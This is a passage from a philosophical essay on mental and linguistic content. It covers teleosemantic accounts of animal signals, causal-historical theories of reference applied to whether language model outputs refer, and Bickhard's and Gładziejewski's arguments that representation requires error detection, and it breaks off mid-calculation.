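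Even without this coincidence, each past success involved a chain of effects. The eye responded to a speck, the tongue caught it, and the frog got nutrients and lived to breed. Neander gives the example of a population of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them graze on higher ground, where better pasture made them healthier. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. So a list of what a trait did for its owners doesn't by itself single out one effect as its function.

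A theorist can add a principle, such as that content depends on what the representation's user needs, or on what its producer responds to. Either principle gives a more definite answer, but it does so by settling something that the history of success and failure left open. Observing more frogs in ponds probably wouldn't show which principle is right.

Millikan's and Neander's accounts can assign very different contents to the same state. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant brain state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill every morning to enjoy something red, and so happen to avoid predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because of this benefit. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are no snorf in the direction of the red thing. Pietroski points out that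 if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk over to it, and that a kimu might not recognise a snorf. He takes the state to be about red, as it is on Neander's account.

Millikan accepts her unusual verdict. She argues that a tortoise must be able to represent something as food, although nutritional value is invisible and so can't directly cause a perception. This is a good point about tortoises, but it is less convincing for the kimu, because Pietroski stipulates that they want to see red, and avoiding snorf plays no part in what they want.

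Some philosophers accept that SNAP has no single exact content. Karl Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. On this view, snapping at the hand is clearly a mistake, but there may be no fact about whether snapping at the pellet is one, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Papineau once held that creatures without beliefs and desires lack determinate contents, though he later gave this up. If Bergman is right, selection can give a state content without settling every question about what that content is.

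### An alarm that is nearly always false

A state can have a history of success without having succeeded often. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In his hypothetical case, clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of "eagle" calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle.

Some numbers show why such a call could persist. Suppose that fleeing costs a monkey 1 unit of fitness and being caught costs 100, that fleeing always works, and that a monkey that ignores a real predator always gets caught. Let $p$ be the probability of a predator given the call. On average, fleeing costs 1 and staying put costs $100p$, so it pays to flee whenever

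$$100p > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{100}.$$

If one alarm call in 20 is correct, a monkey that flees at all 20 loses 20 units, while one that ignores them all loses 100. Fleeing every time therefore saves 80 units per 20 calls, even though 19 are false alarms.

All of the benefit comes from the one call in 20 that a predator causes. The other 19 only waste energy, so they don't help to explain why monkeys call or respond. The content is therefore "predator" and not "predator or cloud". An account that assigned content by the call's most frequent cause would make it "cloud". Papineau compares the call to sperm, which are for fertilising eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

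The call must still depend on the world to some extent. If the chance of a predator were 1 in 20 at every moment, whether or not anyone called, monkeys would do best to flee all the time and the call would make no difference. If the chance is instead 1 in 1,000 when nobody is calling, the average loss is 0.1 from staying put and 1 from fleeing, so it is better to stay. The call is useful because it raises the chance of a predator from below 1 in 100 to above it, even if a predator remains unlikely.

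On Papineau's formula, the call's content is the condition that ensures that fleeing achieves its end of escaping from a predator. A mere chance of a predator, such as a cloud that might have been an eagle, doesn't ensure this. Fleeing was worthwhile only when there was a predator, and on the 19 occasions without one, the monkey would have done better to stay where it was. So on this account the call doesn't mean "there may be a predator", which would make all 20 calls correct.

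Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that evolution depends on practical success, not on truth. The example partly supports them, since an alarm can be useful even if most of its signals are false. But the success that explains why the alarm exists came from the true signals.

### Outcomes that keep happening

Shea's account gives more weight to individual learning and survival. In *Functions for Representation*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he defines a "task function" as an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it across a range of inputs and relevant external conditions. For instance, a squirrel raiding a bird feeder can lose its balance in the wind or fall off the branch and still end up with the nuts.

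Inputs count as different only if they are of different kinds. Temperatures of 20 and 19.5 degrees Celsius may both trigger a response, but they count as one kind of input, while a rise in temperature and a rise in light count as two. Shea allows that the frog's strike, though automatic, could in principle be robust if it meets both conditions.

An outcome is stabilised if its past occurrence helps to explain why the system still produces it. There are three ways in which this can happen:

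- *Natural selection.* Producing the outcome contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of this kind.
- *Learning.* Feedback on the outcome strengthened the individual's tendency to produce it.
- *Persistence.* The outcome helped this individual organism to stay alive, along with its tendency to produce it.

One of Shea's examples is a chickadee, a small North American bird that hides food and later retrieves it from many starting points. All three processes support this behaviour. Birds that retrieved food left more offspring, the individual bird learned from its successes, and it is alive partly because it ate the food it found.

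One of these processes can also operate without the others. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever neither keeps it alive nor helps it breed. If its internal states have contents that explain how it reaches the lever, those contents depend on its own training and not on whether its ancestors ever benefited from levers.

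Persistence is the weakest of the three as a form of feedback. When the bacterium *E. coli* detects that a harmful chemical is getting stronger, it tumbles and swims off in a new direction. If it escapes, its tendency to tumble survives with it, so the escape explains why the tendency is still there. But the escape hasn't shaped the tendency, because the bacterium learned nothing from it and it didn't favour tumbling over the bacterium's other tendencies, which all survived too.

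To have content, a system with a task function must also produce the outcome through internal states that correlate with relevant things in the environment or match their structure. Shea illustrates this with a simple robot that moves along a line to a charger. One internal state tracks its position, and another tracks its distance from the charger and controls the wheels. If the robot reaches the charger, the accuracy of these states explains its success. If interference distorts its reading of its position and it stops elsewhere, misrepresentation explains the failure. In reply to critics, Shea argues that task functions are what make some of a system's outputs count as successes.

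According to the encyclopedia, many plants and bacteria seem to have representations under this definition. Burge thinks this is a serious fault in such theories, because biologists can explain what a bacterium does without attributing content to its states. Some defenders accept the consequence, but others add requirements. Peter Schulte, for example, requires sensory systems with constancy mechanisms, such as those that let an animal register an object's size as the same whether it is near or far away. This would exclude most simple organisms, but an animal would still not need to find out that it had been wrong, because a constancy mechanism compensates for changes in viewing conditions rather than for mistakes the animal has noticed.

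### Whether selection corrects errors

Natural selection is literally past feedback. If pellets had fed frogs and flies had poisoned them, frogs with a different reflex would have left more descendants. So the world has influenced this reflex through the success and failure of earlier frogs.

On Millikan's account, a frog that snaps at pellets all afternoon is wrong every time, even if it never notices an error. It stays hungry after swallowing a pellet, and hunger is a current signal about the state of its body, but that signal needn't have any connection with SNAP. Papineau's and Neander's accounts don't require the frog to notice its errors either.

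A philosopher who thinks content requires error correction might reply that the correction happened in the population. Frogs with poor reflexes died, and the reflex improved. This reply has three problems.

In the first ancestor of frogs in which a mutation connected a moving speck to a strike, the inner state that triggered the strike had no history of success. On a purely historical account, it therefore had no function and no content. When the animal struck at a drifting leaf, it wasted energy but didn't misrepresent anything. So the selection that first gave such states their content can't have been correcting errors in them.

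Another problem is that selection can increase the number of errors. Suppose two monkeys face the same losses as in the alarm example, but each relies on an internal alarm state instead of a call. While four predators come, the jumpy monkey's alarm goes off 80 times, 76 of them falsely. It flees each time, never gets caught and loses 80 units. The careful monkey's alarm goes off 6 times, only 3 of them falsely, but misses one predator. It loses 6 units from fleeing and 100 from being caught, 106 in total. Selection therefore favours the jumpy type, and as it spreads, the share of alarms that are false rises from 50 per cent towards 95. One can say that selection has corrected the more harmful error of missing a predator. But then selection responds to how much harm errors do, and it can replace one very harmful error with 73 less harmful ones.

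The remaining problem is that selection doesn't repair the error. A frog that snaps at too many leaves doesn't change its reflex. It has fewer offspring, so the next generation contains fewer frogs like it. No state of the frog or the population registers that a SNAP was false. In terms of the four kinds of feedback, selection supplies past feedback without detection or repair, and calling it error correction suggests that it supplies all three.

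Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a deeper objection, that selection doesn't supply content at all. They accept that selection can give a state the job of guiding an animal's behaviour, and that the state can fail at this job, but they deny that this makes it true or false. They think real content depends on social practices. Mann and Pain reply that this objection would be fair if teleosemantics merely added a function to a correlation. On Millikan's account, however, the receiver's function specifies which condition the signal has to match, and the signal is false when that condition doesn't hold. This does supply a standard of correctness. It is harder to say whether a person's belief is false by the same standard, and the frog is probably too simple a case to settle that.

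Some states do seem to register errors. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes on the difference between the prediction and what arrives. Pain and Mann (2024) argue in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* that these difference signals represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. If they are right, teleosemantics can explain what an error signal is about. But predictions, like error signals, get their content from the functions of the mechanisms that use them, so a prediction's content doesn't come from having an error signal attached.

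Human reaching shows what repair adds. Shea describes experiments in which people wore prism goggles that shifted everything they saw by 15 degrees. At first they missed the targets they reached for, but with repeated attempts they adapted and hit them again. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, can still correct a reach while it is under way, but they don't adapt to the goggles. On Shea's account, the states that guide their reaching would still have the functions they gained from years of successful reaching. So when such a patient puts on the goggles, those states misrepresent where the target is, and keep doing so however many times the patient misses.

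## A name passed from speaker to speaker and on to a language model: causal-historical accounts

On teleosemantic accounts, a state gets its content from what similar states achieved in the past. Causal-historical accounts, which apply to words and concepts, don't require any earlier success. Imagine that Lucy has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her maths teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano. If her word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted her only belief about Peano, she would instead have said something true about Gödel.

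In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) adapted this example from a paper by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. The two pairs disagree about language models, but both accept that Lucy referred to Peano.

### From a baptism to a stranger

Saul Kripke explained such cases in *Naming and Necessity*. Someone names a person or thing, which philosophers call a baptism even without a ceremony. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and later uses refer to whatever was named at the start of the chain. Speakers don't need a description that identifies the bearer, or even the right spelling. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) imagines that his parents' dog Randy becomes famous online as "Candy" because of a typo, and the misspelled name would still refer to Randy.

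Kripke required that whoever learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, the chain to the emperor breaks and a new one begins.

Lucy can't detect her mistake, since nothing she knows conflicts with what she read. Her teacher can correct her, and she would then presumably admit that she was wrong about Peano. But the correction makes sense only if her word already referred to Peano, so the correction can't have given the word its reference.

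Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. His account of "water" doesn't depend on such experts. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks and behaves like water. On his account, "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there even before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids.

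### How "Madagascar" came to name an island

Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that a chain can be unbroken and still lead to the wrong place. Michaelson tells a simplified version of his example:

1. Until the thirteenth century, "Madagascar" names a part of the African mainland.
2. Marco Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it for whatever they use it for, but he comes to believe that the place is an island.
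3. His readers take over the name with the same intention, and mapmakers label a large island off the east coast of Africa "Madagascar".
4. In about 1500, a storm-driven Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, comes upon a large island roughly where his map shows one, and calls it Madagascar.

The real history is more complicated. Dias called the island Saint Lawrence, and it became known as Madagascar later. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. But the difficulty for Kripke is the same, because everyone in the chain intended to preserve the reference, and the chain leads back to the mainland, yet the name now refers to the island.

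Michaelson replies that a baptism can be unintentional, and that later events can determine whether one has taken place. The nonsense syllables Louis Armstrong improvised on a recording became the first instance of scat singing only because others took up the style. Likewise, calling the island "Madagascar" was either a mistake or the start of a new naming practice, depending on whether people went on to use the name to coordinate their thoughts about the island and their actions toward it. Michaelson thinks the practice probably began with Dias rather than Polo, because Dias had seen the island.

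Nobody corrected Polo's mistake about the name "Madagascar", and the mistaken use became the correct one. If a mapmaker had checked his story with the sailors, the name might still refer to the mainland. The new reference arose without correction, but it did depend on people being in contact with the island while they used the name.

In his later work, Evans distinguished between producers and consumers in a naming practice (Grindrod 2024, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*). Producers can interact with the bearer of the name, recognise it and add new information about it. Consumers only take in and use the information that circulates with the name. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", but we still refer to him when we use it.

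So a person can use a name to refer without ever being able to check anything about its bearer. Someone in the community may need to be able to recognise the bearer, and that person can often find out that something others say about it is false. This is the closest the account comes to requiring error detection, but it applies only to some people at some time. The last people who could recognise Aristotle died more than two thousand years ago. Kripke requires even less, since a single baptism can start a chain and whoever performs it need never discover or correct an error.

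### The octopus on the cable

A language model never encounters the things its training text is about. Bender and Koller conclude in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form could not, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as observable marks, sounds or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

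Their best-known argument is a story about two people who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, studies the messages for a long time, then cuts off one person and impersonates them. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, describes the emergencies that are supposed to expose it. The remaining correspondent sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. Later she is attacked by a bear, grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has no experience of coconuts, bears or sticks, so it is supposed to have nothing useful to say.

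Mandelkern and Linzen reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". People who stood in the right relation to Peano used his name, others passed it on, and some of them wrote pages that engineers train models on. If Lucy can get the name from a webpage without knowing anything true about Peano, a model may be able to do the same. They argue that reference doesn't depend on the beliefs, experiences or recognitional abilities that models obviously lack.

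The octopus story and the reply are partly about different things. The octopus's inability to recognise a coconut or advise on a catapult shows that it lacks knowledge, and perhaps understanding. Putnam couldn't identify elms either, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to them. The octopus seems to meet Kripke's condition, because it is intelligent and wants to pass for the person it replaced, so it can intend to use "coconut" as that person did. On Kripke's account, its word would refer to coconuts. A language model is a harder case, because it is far from clear that it intends anything.

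### What the history leads back to

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history alone doesn't fix what a word refers to. The history of "water" involves H₂O and not XYZ, which helps explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But every encounter with water is also an encounter with oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Dretske faced the same difficulty about the child learning the concept of water.

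Ostertag points out that chemists' usage varies too, and that even in their scientific work they do not always reserve "water" for pure samples of H₂O. A chemist who wants warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one measuring the effects of isotopes will not. So if ordinary speakers defer to chemists, something has to determine which usage they defer to, and Kripke's answer would involve speakers' intentions.

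This is a good objection to the claim that causal history alone gives words their reference, but it is less clear that it counts against models. Human speakers' intentions may have settled long ago that "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, and a model trained on their writing would inherit a word whose reference was already fixed. The question is then whether the model, as the last user in the chain, also needs an intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

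Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), think theories of reference rely too heavily on human psychology. They propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training, even if that information is largely false. The proposal also plausibly explains why "Madagascar" refers to the island. After generations of sailors had visited the island, most of the information associated with the name came from there.

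Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no single dominant source. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information under that name, the proposal implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This would be absurd, so the proposal needs a way to distinguish people who share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that causal relations are everywhere, and that most effects don't represent their causes.

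### A user of names who can never introduce one

Grindrod agrees with the sceptics that pre-training probably doesn't give a model's internal states the kind of content that teleosemantic accounts require. But he thinks it's a mistake to conclude that the model's outputs are meaningless. Words belong to an existing public language, so producing a meaningful word may require less than having a meaningful thought.

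Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of naming practices. He takes their detailed and flexible answers as evidence that training has stored the information that goes with a name. He also cites experiments in which models that had only been pre-trained showed promise at sorting names into those of people, places and organisations. A text-trained model can't meet the bearers of names, so it can't be a producer and depends entirely on people who can meet them. Grindrod considers this an attractive compromise with the sceptics.

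To get this result, Grindrod has to change Evans's account. Evans required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to determine which bearer of a shared name they meant. Grindrod suggests that later events, such as how the rest of a conversation uses the name, might determine this instead, as in Michaelson's account of baptisms. That may work for a long conversation, but it is less helpful for a single sentence that nobody answers.

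Grindrod also applies Millikan's account of public language, which extends her general theory from animal signals to words. Speakers and hearers keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because both benefit from the usual response to it. For example, the function of declarative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from its place in this history of copying, regardless of what is in the speaker's mind. Past feedback therefore matters more here than on Kripke's account, since a word or form that never benefited anyone would tend to die out. But earlier speakers and hearers received that feedback, and the latest user need not have received any.

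The word's function must also help explain why someone or something produced it on this occasion. This excludes an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell a sentence. Grindrod thinks it also excludes a bigram model, a program that chooses each word based only on the one before, but not a large language model, which has picked up many of the factors that lead people to use a word. The difference between the two models seems to be one of degree. A bigram model writes "York" after "New" because people have found it useful to name a city, and it isn't obvious how much more of the history a system has to take into account before its words count as meaningful.

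### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves argue that a language model's outputs are meaningless, because a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its user has the right intentions, and language models don't have them.

To support the first premise, they describe a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people, they think, would judge that Sita said something false. Her intention must then have determined what "bat" meant, although the context strongly favoured another interpretation. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else under different conventions, and a speaker has to pick one set. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal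 led her to use the word, even if she made no conscious decision.

They defend the second premise by arguing that models process tokens without any information about what the tokens mean. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and its input doesn't indicate which kind of data it is processing. "Bat" also enters the network as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. They conclude that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text.

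The point about vectors holds only for the start of the process. As Grindrod explains, the layers of a modern language model repeatedly replace each word's vector with one that depends on the words around it. So "bat" soon has a different vector in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the model can't distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

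The examples also give the first premise only limited support. Sita's case shows that an intention can override the context, but not that the context settles nothing when there is no such intention. Kripke's aardvark example similarly shows that a decision to rename something can break a chain, but not that every continuation of a chain needs a decision. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe another case in which Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind of bat is meant. They accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines the content of her report. Such cases may be rare among people, but most of what a language model writes might be like this.

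Unlike Sita, who repeats a single remark, a model draws on many uses of both words. But when a model writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly, "bat" is probable at that point mostly because of texts about animals. The output's history may therefore determine the right meaning without an intention. It won't always do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If a model wrote this and the surrounding text didn't settle which woman was wearing whose glasses, there may be no fact about exactly what the second sentence meant. But it would still mean that one of them was wearing red glasses, so it would be partly indeterminate rather than meaningless.

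Other replies distinguish establishing a convention from following one. Emma Borg, whom Grindrod cites, has argued that people's intentions may have been needed to establish what words mean without being needed each time someone uses them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies. A model copies individual tokens and combines them in new ways, which they argue are sensitive to whether the result is intelligible.

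Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because a copier preserves the meaning of the original. They imagine a community whose language shares English syntax but has completely different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics as English texts, training would produce the same weights and the same outputs. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. That may be right, but an externalist would expect the same weights to produce words with different referents in the two communities, just as speakers with the same beliefs refer to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth. So the thought experiment counts against the claim that a model is sensitive to meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the model's words have inherited meaning.

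Sceptics have a better example in a parrot that learns to squawk "Napoleon" from its owner. The squawk's causal history traces back to the emperor, but few people would say that the parrot has referred to him, so a place in the causal chain doesn't seem to be enough for reference. Kripke would say that the parrot lacks the required intention, and Grindrod could say that it has stored none of the information that goes with the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any required intention must be very undemanding, something like an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they admit that they have no clear argument that models can have it.

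### Whether inherited reference is too thin

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass from human writing to a model, but worries that this makes reference "too thin". Tracing an output back to an object doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or how it stays on the same topic. Rhee proposes that reference consists in a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and practices of correction by which people converge on the same thing. Models lack human memory and perception, but training may give them a derivative profile by turning patterns in human language into numerical relations.

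His main reason is that we can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge that they are referring to Paris from what they do in public, including whether they accept corrections. This describes our evidence well, but it doesn't show that reference consists in such behavior. Lucy has almost no profile for Peano, and the one description she has fits Gödel better, yet she referred to Peano. A profile seems to explain what a speaker can do with a reference more than how she came to have it, though it might explain what the parrot is missing.

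Rhee contrasts two other recent positions. Koch (2025) argues that a model's outputs can inherit the reference of names and some related terms through a chain of use. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) set much stricter conditions, but for the model's internal states rather than its outputs. They say these states must carry information about the world and have acquired the function of doing so through a process of selection.

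### The word and the state that produced it

What an output word refers to is a separate question from what an internal state represents. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes reference through chains of communication from reference through a model's internal picture of the world. He thinks models have both, and that chains are the more natural basis for proper names while internal structure is the more natural basis for concepts such as colours.

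A word can refer to something even if no state of the machine that produced the word represents that thing. If a photocopier copies a page about Peano, the word "Peano" on the copy refers to him, and a false sentence on the page is still false on the copy. But the pattern of charge on the copier's drum, which determines where the toner goes, doesn't represent him. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the copy is meaningful.

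The same could be true of a language model. Suppose that the activations behind its next word represent only which tokens are likely to follow. If the model's words inherit their reference, the sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would still be a false claim about Peano, even though the activations might represent those likelihoods accurately. Showing that the activations are also about Peano would require a further argument about how the model uses them.

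In Lucy's case, the chain seems to give content to a mental state as well as to her sentence. She believes something about Peano, and the belief is false even if she never tells anyone. On a causal-historical account of her concept, she could have this belief without any contact with Peano or any way of detecting her error. But she did need to use the name in her thinking, where it can combine with other concepts and lead her to further conclusions. A copier doesn't do this with a name. Whether a text-trained network does this depends on what happens inside it.

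## An agent whose action fails: must the system be able to detect its errors?

None of the accounts so far requires a system to detect its own errors. The frog never discovers that a pellet isn't food, and Lucy may never discover that Peano didn't prove the incompleteness of arithmetic. But some philosophers think a system's states have content only if the system itself can detect when they are false.

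### Macbeth and the frog

In Shakespeare's play, Macbeth sees a dagger in the air and tries to grab it. His hand closes on nothing, and he decides that the dagger comes from his own fevered brain. Fodor compared Macbeth with the frog in a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote. Macbeth sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger, just as the frog sometimes snaps at a pellet. But Macbeth is "in a position to recover", whereas the frog cannot tell flies from pellets.

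Macbeth only partly recovers from his error. He expects to feel a handle, doesn't feel one, and takes this as a reason to doubt his eyes. He stops believing there is a dagger in front of him but goes on seeing it, as he complains in the same speech.

According to Bielecka and Miłkowski, Fodor treated the ability to detect an error only as evidence that a content was part of a creature's psychology. They report that Donald Davidson went further, insisting that a creature truly errs only if it recognises the error. Read strictly, this condition would rule out undiscovered mistakes, so it is more plausible to require only that the creature be able to recognise its mistakes.

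### Bickhard's argument

Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, starts from the usual requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. He strengthens it by requiring that the system that has the representation be able to detect that it is wrong. His reasons come partly from truth and partly from learning:

1. Content that doesn't depend on an observer, user or designer must be true or false for the system itself.
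2. A state can be false for a system only if the system could, at least in principle, detect that it is false.
3. Learning to represent something requires the learner's errors to guide what it does next.
4. Errors can guide a system only if it can detect them.
5. So a system whose states have content of their own must be able to detect errors in them.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The premises about learning give a separate reason, which covers only systems that learn.

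Bickhard builds the second premise into the phrase "for the system" without really arguing for it. The phrase can mean two things. In one sense, a state is false for a system if the falsehood belongs to the system's own state and affects how well the system does, just as a falling branch is bad for a hiker who never sees it coming. In the other sense, a state is false for a system only if the system has some access to the falsehood. Bickhard wants to exclude content that exists only from an observer's point of view, like the fuel gauge's. The first sense is enough for that, because a frog that strikes at a pellet wastes its effort whether or not anyone is watching.

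His argument about learning is stronger. If a system can't register its errors in any way, he says, then whatever it seems to learn must have been there from the start or come from a designer. But the frog's reflex was there from the start, so premises about learning don't settle whether it has content.

Bickhard also uses the requirement against rival theories. A frog can't consult the evolutionary history of its fly detector to find out that it has mistaken a pebble for a fly, and no creature can work out which of its links with the world depend asymmetrically on which others. Only an outside observer could do either, so he concludes that on these theories nothing is a representation for the system itself.

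This confuses what makes a state false with what reveals that it is false. A shopper can count her coins and discover that a cashier has given her too little change without knowing what gives money its value. Similarly, a frog that tasted pellets and spat them out could detect its mistake without knowing anything about its ancestors, even if their history is what made it a mistake.

One of Bickhard's examples does count against Fodor's theory. A transmitter molecule binds to a receptor on a cell's surface and sets off a response inside. A poison molecule with a similar shape can set off the same response, but only because the transmitter can, and not the other way round. Fodor's theory associates this pattern, asymmetric dependence, with error. Yet the cell has only responded harmfully to the poison, and it seems far-fetched to say that the cell has misrepresented it. Something more than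 asymmetric dependence must distinguish misrepresentation from malfunction. Bickhard thinks this is error detection, although a defender of teleosemantics would look for it in the function of whatever uses the signal.

### An outcome that fails to arrive

Bickhard's own account begins with the problem of choosing what to do. A frog that sees a fly can flick out its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably do better to jump into the water. To choose, it needs some internal sign of which actions are available and how each will turn out. If the outcomes were events in the outside world, the frog would already have to represent them, and the account would be circular. Bickhard therefore makes them internal states of the frog:

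1. Something the frog sees activates a pointer to a routine, such as the tongue strike.
2. Another pointer links this routine to an internal state in which it should end, such as the state that normally follows swallowing.
3. The frog selects the strike and carries it out.
4. The strike ends either in that state or in some other, and this difference can affect what the frog does next.

None of these steps requires a representation of a fly. But the strike will end in the expected state only if the frog's surroundings are suitable, so the pointers presuppose that they are. This presupposition, which can be false, is the most basic kind of content on Bickhard's account. The frog can detect the error just by ending up in an internal state other than the expected one, without comparing that state with the world.

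He explains more familiar contents as networks of such expectations. A child can look at a toy block, drop it, throw it or chew it, and she can still do the others after doing any one of them. This pattern survives when she puts the block away in a box, but not when someone burns or crushes it. On his account, the simplest form of representing an object is having a stable pattern of this kind.

In *The interactivist model* (2009), Bickhard derives the standards for an action's success from thermodynamics. An atom stays as it is unless enough energy hits it, whereas an organism has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings or it dies. He counts an action as a success if it helps keep this exchange going.

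The pellet shows a difficulty with the model. If the frog expects the state that follows swallowing, a pellet produces that state, so the frog was right. If it expects a state that depends on digestion, it was wrong and might even register the error an hour later. The question of whether the frog represents food or a small moving thing therefore becomes a question about which internal outcome it expects. This may be easier to answer, since researchers could in principle find out which state affects the frog's later behaviour. But whichever state it is, anything in the environment that reliably leads to it makes the frog right, including a perfect imitation of food.

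### A car with a map inside it

In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) adopts Bickhard's requirement as one of four conditions on a representational mechanism. He illustrates the conditions with Cummins's imaginary car, which has to drive itself along an S-shaped track. The car contains an S-shaped groove. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel.

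- *Structural resemblance.* The car gets through only if the groove has the same shape as the track.
- *Action guidance.* The groove controls the steering.
- *Decouplability.* The groove works without being in causal contact with the track. In a more advanced version, the car can test several grooves before it sets off, by running a miniature car along a miniature track.
- *Error detection.* The car can register that it is using the wrong groove.

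Resemblance and guidance aren't enough on their own for representation, because a key must match its lock to open a door but doesn't represent the lock.

The car could detect errors in two ways. Sensors on its sides could count how often it bounces off the edge of the track, and after a certain number of bounces the car would stop and choose another groove. Or the car could record the distances to the edges during the miniature run, compare them with the distances on the real track, and stop when the difference gets too large. Gładziejewski thinks the brain does something like this if the theory of predictive processing is right.

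Gładziejewski offers the four conditions only as jointly sufficient, though philosophers sometimes treat error detection as necessary because of such accounts. He doubts that representation has a definition, and wants his mechanisms to resemble typical representations closely enough to count as representational. But he later writes that a mechanism "needs" the means to detect errors if it is to be genuinely representational, which is hard to reconcile with offering the conditions only as sufficient. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023), which defends the same kind of account, states more plainly that its criteria are not necessary conditions for cognitive representation.

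Gładziejewski's account also explains the groove's content without appealing to error detection. He points out that one can't explain how a system detects a false representation without first explaining what makes it false. In his sketch, the groove's content is the shape of track on which it would guide the car successfully. If the actual track has a different shape, the car crashes, and the groove has misrepresented the track. This is also true of the basic car, which has no sensors and will crash again on every attempt.

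He includes error detection mainly because of an analogy with ordinary maps. Someone who follows a map and fails to arrive can conclude that the map is wrong. But the traveller, not the map, detects the error, so the analogy supports at most a requirement that whatever uses a representation be able to detect errors.

### What checks the checker?

A car can't compare its groove directly with the track. It has to rely on other internal states, such as signals from its sensors. If those signals are also representations, and every representation needs something that can detect its errors, then the sensors need further sensors, and so on without end.

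Gładziejewski avoids this regress by denying that the detector has to represent anything. It only has to react reliably when the map is false, as a simple switch might. But this makes the requirement very easy to meet. Bielecka and Miłkowski discuss the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine using weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. The governor reacts to a difference between the actual and the desired speed but, like the thermostat with the warped strip, it can't detect when its own indication is wrong. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that reacting to a discrepancy isn't enough for representation.

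Their alternative is a controller with two or more independent speed indicators. If one shows 60 revolutions per minute and another shows 50, at least one is wrong, and the controller can respond to the mismatch. The regress stops because the indicators check each other. Bielecka's book *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019) develops the idea as an extension of Bickhard's criterion, on which a system detects errors by finding inconsistencies in its own information.

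How good such a check is depends on whether the indicators really are independent. Suppose that each is wrong in 1 hour out of 100. If their faults are unrelated, the probability that both are wrong in the same hour is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

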